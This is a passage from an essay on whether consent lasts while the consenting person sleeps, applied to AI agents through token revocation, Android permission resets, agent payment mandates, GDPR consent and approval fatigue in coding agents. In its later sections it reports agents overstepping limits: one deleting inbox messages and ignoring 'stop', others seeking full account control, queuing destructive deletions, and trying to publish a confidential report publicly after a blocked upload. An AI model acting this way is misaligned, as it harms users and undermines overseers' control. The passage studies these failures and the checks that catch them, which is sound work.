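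- **Telling the other servers.** The issuer can notify the calendar's server of a withdrawal. In 2013 there was no standard way to do this. Lodderstedt and colleagues also note that news of a revocation can reach some servers before others.
- **Using shorter tokens.** A five-minute token limits the delay to five minutes, but a program that works all day then has to renew it 288 times instead of 24.

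The draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens and makes her sign in again before any program gets new ones. This would help after a security breach, when nobody knows which tokens a thief has. It would not suit someone who wants to stop one program and keep the others. A server that never checks with the issuer might also keep accepting self-contained tokens until they expire.

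Not every service has this delay. According to Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), any attempt to use a revoked token with its services produces an error. But in ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, Harry Varatharasan of the identity-checking company ComplyCube describes a familiar problem for businesses, in which an AI agent's credentials stay valid for hours after someone revokes the permission behind them. He calls the authority "stale" in such cases, even if nobody has stolen the credentials.

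### Permissions that lapse through disuse

Being able to withdraw permission doesn't protect people who have forgotten that they gave it. Android therefore removes permissions from apps that the owner has stopped using. Bitdefender's *Google Prepares to Reset App Permissions on Billions of Devices* quotes Google's explanation that the feature resets permissions an app requested through a prompt if nobody has used the app "for a few months". The feature first appeared in Android 11, and Google (2021) announced that it would extend it to phones running Android 6 to 10 from December 2021. Owners can turn it off for particular apps.

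A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company had left "a few months" vague so that nobody could exploit a precise figure. In billauer.co.il's *Android 12*, a phone owner reports finding a limit of 7,776,000,000 milliseconds, or 90 days, on his phone. He was annoyed that he couldn't find a way to turn the feature off for all his apps at once, and suspected that Google didn't consider owners responsible enough to decide.

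A secret time limit would be unfair to the teenager, because she could take the car without knowing that her permission had run out. An app can't overstep by accident in this way, because once Android has reset its permission to use the phone's location, it can't get the location. Android also notifies the phone's owner when it puts unused apps into hibernation, according to the Android Open Source Project.

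Under Android's rule, a standing permission to use the car, given in March and never used, would have ended by the summer, and a teenager who wanted the car in November would have to ask again. The rule makes sense for phones because their owners may have dozens of apps and forget most of them, and an app that has lost a permission can get it back with one prompt. A parent has given far fewer permissions and can usually remember them, so the rule doesn't show that ordinary permissions expire when unused. Still, the parent who had forgotten the March permission by November might be glad of such a rule.

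Rules that end permissions after disuse also differ in whose use counts. Google's refresh tokens expire if a program doesn't use them for six months, according to Nango. A backup program that runs every night will never lose its token this way, even if its user has forgotten that it exists. On Android, by contrast, an app can lose its permissions while it is still running in the background. The Register gives the example of a child safety app that relies on location data, which may need an exemption. Android's rule therefore depends on whether the person who gave the permission still takes an interest. It is a mild form of the renewal view, in which opening the app every few months is enough to renew the permission.

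### Purchases while the buyer is asleep

An AI agent that shops overnight needs the buyer's permission and a way to prove to the shop that it has it. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide that proof, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards. The alliance confirmed the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The current version, 0.2, adds support for payments made when the buyer isn't present, the FIDO Alliance reports.

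AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who asks an agent to buy some shoes when the price drops below $100. The purchase then takes place in six steps:

1. The agent repeats back what it understands the buyer to want and draws up the limits.
2. The buyer reviews them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model involved.
3. The buyer approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs two "open mandates". One covers what the agent may buy and where, and the other covers payment.
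4. The buyer leaves.
5. When the agent finds suitable shoes, it gets a signed order from the shop and signs "closed mandates" for that particular order with its own key.
6. The shop and the payment companies check that the closed mandates fit the limits in the open ones.

As in the sleeping-parent case, the consent the buyer gives at the third step is still valid at the sixth, even if the buyer is asleep by then. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the buyer can limit the amount, the payee, the card and the date. For a standing permission, the buyer can also set how often the agent may pay, the maximum number of payments and a total budget, such as one payment a month for up to twelve months.

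A mandate can also have an expiry time. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest time in which the agent can finish the task, but doesn't require an expiry time. In the sample documents, the buyer agrees to pay up to $200 for some gold trainers, and the mandate expires an hour later. The agent signs a payment of $199 after only thirteen seconds. An hour is too short for someone waiting for a price to fall, which may take weeks. Elsewhere the documentation describes mandates as "long-lived" and advises limiting how long they stay active.

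Buyers have less help with withdrawing permission. The documentation recommends that the shopping agent let buyers manage active mandates and notify them of what it is doing, but it doesn't specify how a buyer withdraws a mandate. The checks it lists for the shop cover the signatures, the order and the buyer's limits, with no separate step for checking whether the buyer has cancelled. Cancellation therefore depends largely on the software that made the purchase possible. AP2's designers assume that any AI model could be an attacker, so leaving cancellation to the model would be unwise. Ordinary code could control the agent's signing key and refuse to sign for a cancelled mandate.

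A successful purchase often uses up the mandate. AP2 forbids agents to reuse an open mandate unless they have a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to, so the rule partly relies on the agent's own software.

AP2 handles doubt more cautiously than the consent model of Apeiron and colleagues, in which a permission stays active until something in the record ends it. If a shop's software doesn't recognise one of the buyer's limits, it must treat the purchase as failing that limit. The shop can then bring the buyer back to approve the order in person. This is like telling a teenager to wake the parent if she isn't sure, which is much less trouble than waking the parent every time.

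A permission can still depend on assumptions that its limits don't state. Suppose a buyer authorises an agent to buy two concert tickets, and the singer drops out before they go on sale. The tickets may still meet every limit on item, seller, price and date. A friend who had agreed to get them would probably ring the buyer first, because the news gives her good reason to think the buyer no longer wants them. The agent could also check first, but the signed limits would not make the shop refuse the sale.

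In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida (2025) explains how European law would treat such purchases. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it binds its user only if it acts under a mandate that other people can rely on. If it goes beyond the mandate, the user generally isn't bound, unless the agent appeared to have authority. The EU's planned digital identity wallets could carry proof of the mandate, including its spending cap and duration, though much depends on how countries implement them.

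### Withdrawal and renewal under European data law

A user who lets a program read her calendar also lets its maker process personal data about her. If the maker relies on her consent to do so, Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets her withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. According to National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*, she must also be able to withdraw without detriment, such as a worse service.

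The requirement that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give also affects how companies may ask for it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, does not accept scrolling down a web page as consent. Manatt's *EDPB Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR* reports that one reason is that a website could hardly offer an equally easy way to withdraw. By the same standard, a company that gets consent with one click shouldn't make people go through five menus to withdraw it.

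The rule requires withdrawing consent to be at least as easy as giving it. Sun would go further and set a lower standard for withdrawing than for consenting. The rule doesn't require the user to be able to withdraw at every moment. A sleeping user can't click the button to consent or the button to withdraw, so neither is easier for her, and her consent lasts through the night.

A button for refusing or withdrawing consent may be easy to click and still have no effect. ITPro reports that, after Google removed a privacy setting from its Analytics product, 56% of sites in Europe kept tracking users who had rejected cookies, up from 52% before. The article doesn't explain how the figures were measured, and it covers users who refused from the start, not those who withdrew consent later. But a site that keeps tracking users who refuse will probably also keep tracking those who withdraw.

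The GDPR sets no limit on how long consent lasts. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), as summarised by National Law Review, advise companies to refresh consent at "appropriate intervals", depending on the context, what the original consent covered and what the person expects. Aphaia, a data protection consultancy, describes this as a best-practice recommendation, so consent doesn't automatically end when an interval has passed. This resembles the version of the renewal view on which permission persists but the receiver ought to check it from time to time. Likewise, a teenager given standing permission in March might ask in November whether it's still all right, and could drive to work in the meantime.

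American regulators have sometimes set how often consent must be refreshed. The Federal Trade Commission told the data company InMarket that every six months it must refresh people's consent to the use of their precise location, according to JD Supra's *A helpful guide on data processing*.

Asking often also has a drawback, because people who see the same request every week may click "yes" to make it go away. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that a company refused consent for cookies or similar tracking would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. This one would treat a refusal much as ordinary morality treats a parent's "no", which still stands when the teenager keeps asking.

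Under the EDPB's guidelines, consent also stops being valid if the processing of the data changes considerably. The company then has to obtain new consent, however recently the person agreed. Someone who last week let a program read her calendar to schedule meetings hasn't agreed to let it advertise holidays to her today.

### What ends each permission

The table groups these designs by what ends the permission and shows how much the person who gave it has to do in each case.

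| What ends it | Examples | What the giver must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Removing a program from an account, cancelling a mandate, withdrawing consent under the GDPR | Remember the permission and find the control | It may take effect late |
| A clock | Access tokens, mandates with an expiry time | Nothing, once someone has set the time | It can end too early or too late |
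| Disuse | Android's permission reset, Google's refresh tokens | Nothing | A forgotten program may still be using its token |
| A change of purpose | The EDPB's rule on changed processing | Nothing, if someone detects the change | Software can rarely detect it |

A sleeping person can't revoke a permission, so overnight it can end only in one of the other three ways. A time limit is the simplest, and the parent set one by saying "tonight". Detecting a change of purpose is much harder, because a token determines which data a program can reach but not what the program does with it afterwards.

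ITPro describes an AI agent that has permission to read a company's customer records and separate permission to write to its marketing system. If the agent copies customers' details from one to the other, it stays within its permissions, but the customers never agreed to this use of their data. Maurice Sikkink of the analytics company Stormly tells ITPro that asking for consent at every step would make agents "almost pointless". He would rather keep them within a clear boundary and record how they got from the user's request to the result. The company could use the record to find out afterwards what the agent had done, but only the boundary could have stopped it from copying the data.

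## Does the parent's case carry over to AI agents?

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a set of the company's customer stories about its own AI agent, describes a user called Kai who started the agent at ten one evening. The agent worked until five in the morning and had three proposals for code changes ready. Kai presumably slept through most of this, but the agent's permission to work on the code didn't end at bedtime, just as the teenager's permission to take the car didn't end when the parent fell asleep.

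The two cases differ in that an AI agent works for its user, whereas the teenager's evening is her own. An agent is therefore more like a representative, and the agency-law rule on changed circumstances, which was too strict for the teenager, suits it better. (A program probably can't owe anyone a duty, so strictly speaking the user's permission releases the people who make and run it.)

### What the receiver can do in one night

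The teenager makes one trip, or two if she forgets her wallet. An agent can take hundreds of steps before morning, and any of them might go beyond what the user wanted. Suppose the chance of this is one in a thousand at each step. Over three steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 0.3%. Over 600 steps, it is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, but someone could reasonably trust an agent with a short errand and not with a night's work.

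The result would be the same if the user were awake at a concert, so it is a reason to narrow the permission's scope but not to end it at bedtime. A time limit works for the car because a teenager can drive only so far in an evening. The amount an agent does in an hour varies much more, so a cap on spending, messages or changed files may limit it better than a time limit.

An agent may also be worse than the teenager at judging what the sleeper would want, since the teenager has lived with the parent for years. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI agents to write and run code. They found that 65% step in because an agent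 has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% because it has changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

A sleeping user can't make these corrections. The permission still lasts, but it should cover less than it would if the user were watching, and the user should clarify ambiguous instructions before going to bed.

Agents can also lose track of what the user said. According to OpenAI, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the system shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model still has. Suppose a user says "don't email the client" in the morning, and by the afternoon the model no longer has that instruction. The permission still excludes the email, just as a parent's "not on the motorway" still applies if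 the teenager forgets it. But the agent can't follow a limit it no longer has, so the program that runs the agent should store important limits separately and check actions against them.

### Other agents and new versions

The parent's permission usually doesn't cover a friend driving the car. AI agents often pass parts of a task to other agents without the user seeing what those agents do. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said of such sub-agents' actions and instructions that "you can't really perceive that".

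Apeiron describes a person who lets an agent send meeting invitations and pass this permission on to other agents. One of these agents then invites somebody the person doesn't want there. Apeiron asks whether the person has waived the right to decide who joins the meeting. It seems they haven't, because someone who lets others forward invitations normally assumes that they will invite people with a reason to attend. But an agent several steps down the chain may know only the meeting's time and title, so it can't tell who has a reason to attend. The permission should therefore be narrower, with a limit on how far it can be passed on and a requirement that its conditions be passed on with it. The user has less reason to object when an agent splits work among copies of itself that have the same instructions and limits.

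A company can change an agent while a permission is in force, whereas the teenager who comes home at midnight is the same person who left at ten. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before every command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Users who had pinned a different default would keep it, and those who had never chosen one would get a notice.

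Someone who gave the agent a standing permission in July, expecting it to ask about each command, could no longer rely on that in August. The notice matters because it gives that person a chance to object. Replacing the underlying model could be a bigger change, because experience with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents to the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant one to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation.

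A major update can therefore end a standing permission, just as permission for one driver doesn't cover another. A small bug fix doesn't make the agent a different receiver, and it isn't a good reason to wake someone up. If a task is already under way, the company could let the agent finish it on the version the user started with.

### What the user can find out in the morning

A parent can check the car for dents afterwards, but a confidential file looks the same after an agent has read it and sent a copy elsewhere. A record of the agent's actions would help, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed to take.

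This difference weakens the case for letting consent persist, at least for some acts. Advance consent to acts on an unconscious person was doubtful partly because the person might never discover an error or abuse. A leaked contract is far less serious than an assault, but the contract's owner may be equally unable to discover or reverse the leak. For acts like this, a general "yes" at bedtime seems insufficient, and the agent should get approval just before acting. It can carry on with work that the user can inspect and undo.

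### An agent that lends the car

Apeiron left open what an AI agent should do when it has lent out someone's car and the conditions of the loan are no longer met. Adding some details makes the question easier to answer.

Suppose a parent lets an agent manage the family car, which unlocks with a code. While the parent is asleep, a neighbour asks to borrow it. The agent lends it to her on the parent's terms that she stay sober and be back by midnight. At a quarter to twelve, the police close a bridge, and she can't get home before one.

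The parent has permitted the agent to lend the car, and the agent, acting for the parent, has permitted the neighbour to drive it until midnight. After midnight she may still drive the car home, as the teenager could after her detour to the coast. But the agent can't let her keep the car for another hour to see a friend unless the parent has authorised the agent to change the terms. The parent may have chosen midnight because they need the car for a night shift.

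The agent doesn't have to decide whether to extend the loan. It can tell the neighbour to come straight home, which she may do anyway, and leave the parent a message. If it knows about the night shift, it should wake the parent, who can then find another way to get to work.

If the neighbour has been drinking, she may not drive the car home at all. The agent should tell her to leave it parked, and wake the parent if the car can't stay there. These answers depend on the purpose of each condition, which a list containing only "midnight" and "sober" doesn't explain. The parent could help the agent by adding instructions such as "if she's late, she should come straight back" and "if she's had a drink, ring me".

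The agent can withdraw the neighbour's permission, but that won't bring the car back, so it should check the most important conditions before it unlocks the car. The parent's permission to the agent lasts through the night, but it doesn't cover every decision the agent might need to make.

### Approval at every step

A parent who wants a phone call at every junction gains little by letting someone else drive. Similarly, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that when an agent asks before every change, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

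Frequent requests also protect people less than they seem to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic says Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. The company accepts that this could just mean most requests are harmless, so it also tested whether people notice a dangerous one.

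A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more permission requests.

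Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the product that did better. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% is better evidence of fatigue than the overall figure, provided the people with longer sessions weren't less careful to begin with.

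Two independent surveys also suggest this, though both rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they surveyed often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who reported none. This difference remained after allowing for how often and how long people had used agents. Salerno and colleagues found that 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

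Some requests are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what it would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

A careless click can still be valid consent, just as a parent's unthinking "take the car" can. So a user who clicks without reading has probably given permission, at least for what the request made clear. Frequent requests are therefore risky, because each time the user might permit something the original instructions didn't cover.

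### Rules that people set in advance

If people can't review every action, they could set rules before they go to bed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task the participants had given it.

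Yan divided the participants into three groups. The first approved or refused each action. For the second, an AI model had allowed some actions in advance and left the rest for the participants to decide. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The first group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, and the second blocked 53.9%. The group that set rules blocked 97 of 245, or 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were asked to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-setting group and the first group remained statistically reliable.

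Users sometimes want the agent to take an extra action. Someone offered $12 travel insurance may gladly accept, and that gives the agent permission to buy it. But participants had also said beforehand how they wanted the agent to handle particular actions. In the group that set rules, 56 of the extra actions that came up for approval were ones the same person had earlier marked "never", and participants approved 24 of them. People can change their minds, but it seems unlikely that they did so deliberately all 24 times in a session lasting about eleven minutes.

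The "ask" option also works poorly overnight, because a sleeping user can't answer and the agent has to wait or wake them. Someone who chooses "ask" for everything and then goes to bed has in effect chosen the renewal view, and may find in the morning that the agent stopped soon after they fell asleep.

People sometimes make firm decisions in advance. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users also learn more from them about what they're agreeing to. A parent can respond more usefully to "I'm going to Leeds and staying the night" than to "I'm turning left". Approving a plan before bed therefore seems better than approving hundreds of steps.

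Time limits help with permissions that people give and forget. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that choosing "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts. Such standing permissions appear to be common. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A time limit would end such a rule even if the user forgot it, but wouldn't narrow what the rule allowed until then.

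According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that users gave it more freedom as they gained experience. A summary of the study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, says it covered millions of interactions and that the very longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in, which works only while they're awake.

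### What the developers prescribe

Both Anthropic and OpenAI let an agent continue without fresh approval for every step, but both treat some actions differently from the rest. In auto mode, Anthropic's automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. The check should never allow certain actions, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and it ignores the user's rules if they are broad enough to permit any command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

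Using an agent in auto mode is like going to bed while a grandparent stays up. The grandparent can stop the teenager from leaving drunk but can't give away the car, because it isn't theirs. Likewise, the automated check can enforce the limits of the user's permission but can't renew it or add to it. Anthropic describes the agent in auto mode as making permission decisions "on your behalf", which is accurate only for decisions the user has left to it. The check also let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test.

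The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the companies that build on its models, then the user's. If two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one, so a user who wakes up and says "stop" overrides what they said at bedtime. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, but consider how much time has passed.

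That guidance is about interpreting conversations, but it suits permissions too. An instruction given at ten o'clock still counts at three, but one given last spring may not. OpenAI also tells its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The *Model Spec* acknowledges that OpenAI's released models don't yet fully follow these rules.

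### When agents don't keep to the limits

How long a permission lasts matters less if the agent doesn't stay within it. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She was awake and clearly revoked her permission, but this didn't protect her. Users need a way to stop an agent even if the AI model doesn't follow instructions, such as a control that cuts off its access to the inbox.

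Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the automated check stopped an agent. In one, an employee wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website.

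A shorter permission wouldn't have prevented any of this, because an agent can publish a confidential report in its first minute. A rule against publishing could have, but only if the software recognised what the agent was about to do. Yan also built a program that uses an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked.

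The failed upload also raises the question of what a refusal covers. If a parent says "you can't take the car" because the brakes are faulty, the teenager may still borrow her aunt's, but if the reason is ice on the roads, the refusal covers her aunt's car too. Before a blocked agent tries another method, it has to determine which kind of refusal it has received. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

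### Asking again after a material change

The most plausible rule for AI agents is that the user's consent lasts within stated limits, but the agent should ask again if something important changes. This protects people better than a fixed list of limits alone, because nobody can list every change in advance. For example, an agent with permission to buy concert tickets should ask again if the singer drops out.

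It is hard to decide which changes are important, or "material". Counting every change that would have led the user to say no is too broad, since it would include a bad dream. A list of sensitive categories is easier to apply but too crude. In Yan's study, participants judged two examples from each of the four categories before the simulated day. In the group that set rules, people gave different answers to the two examples in 66 out of 140 cases. So even for one person, knowing that an action spends money often isn't enough to tell whether they would want to approve it.

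People also differ in how much independence they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers about this for eleven activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. So a standard list of changes that require new consent would lead agents to interrupt some users too often and others not often enough. Users' past experience may be a better guide. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted it to check with them about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others.

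The test from agency law is better than a list or a guess about every possible objection. A change is material if the agent has information that should lead it to conclude the user may no longer want the action. This covers the cancelled singer and excludes the bad dream. But the test relies on the agent's judgement, and doubts about that judgement were one reason for setting limits. It therefore works best as an addition to firm limits. An agent can use its judgement to stop earlier than the limits require, but not to go beyond them.

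The agent also doesn't have to classify every change correctly, because it can consider what would happen if it waited. If the user is asleep and the action can wait until morning, the agent can leave it and work on something else. If the action is easy to undo and clearly within the limits, the agent can go ahead and tell the user later. The hard cases are actions that can neither wait nor be undone, such as buying the last seats on a flight whose departure time has just changed. If the airline offers a free hold, the agent can reserve the seats and let the user decide in the morning. Otherwise it should try to wake the user, and let the seats go if the user can't be reached.
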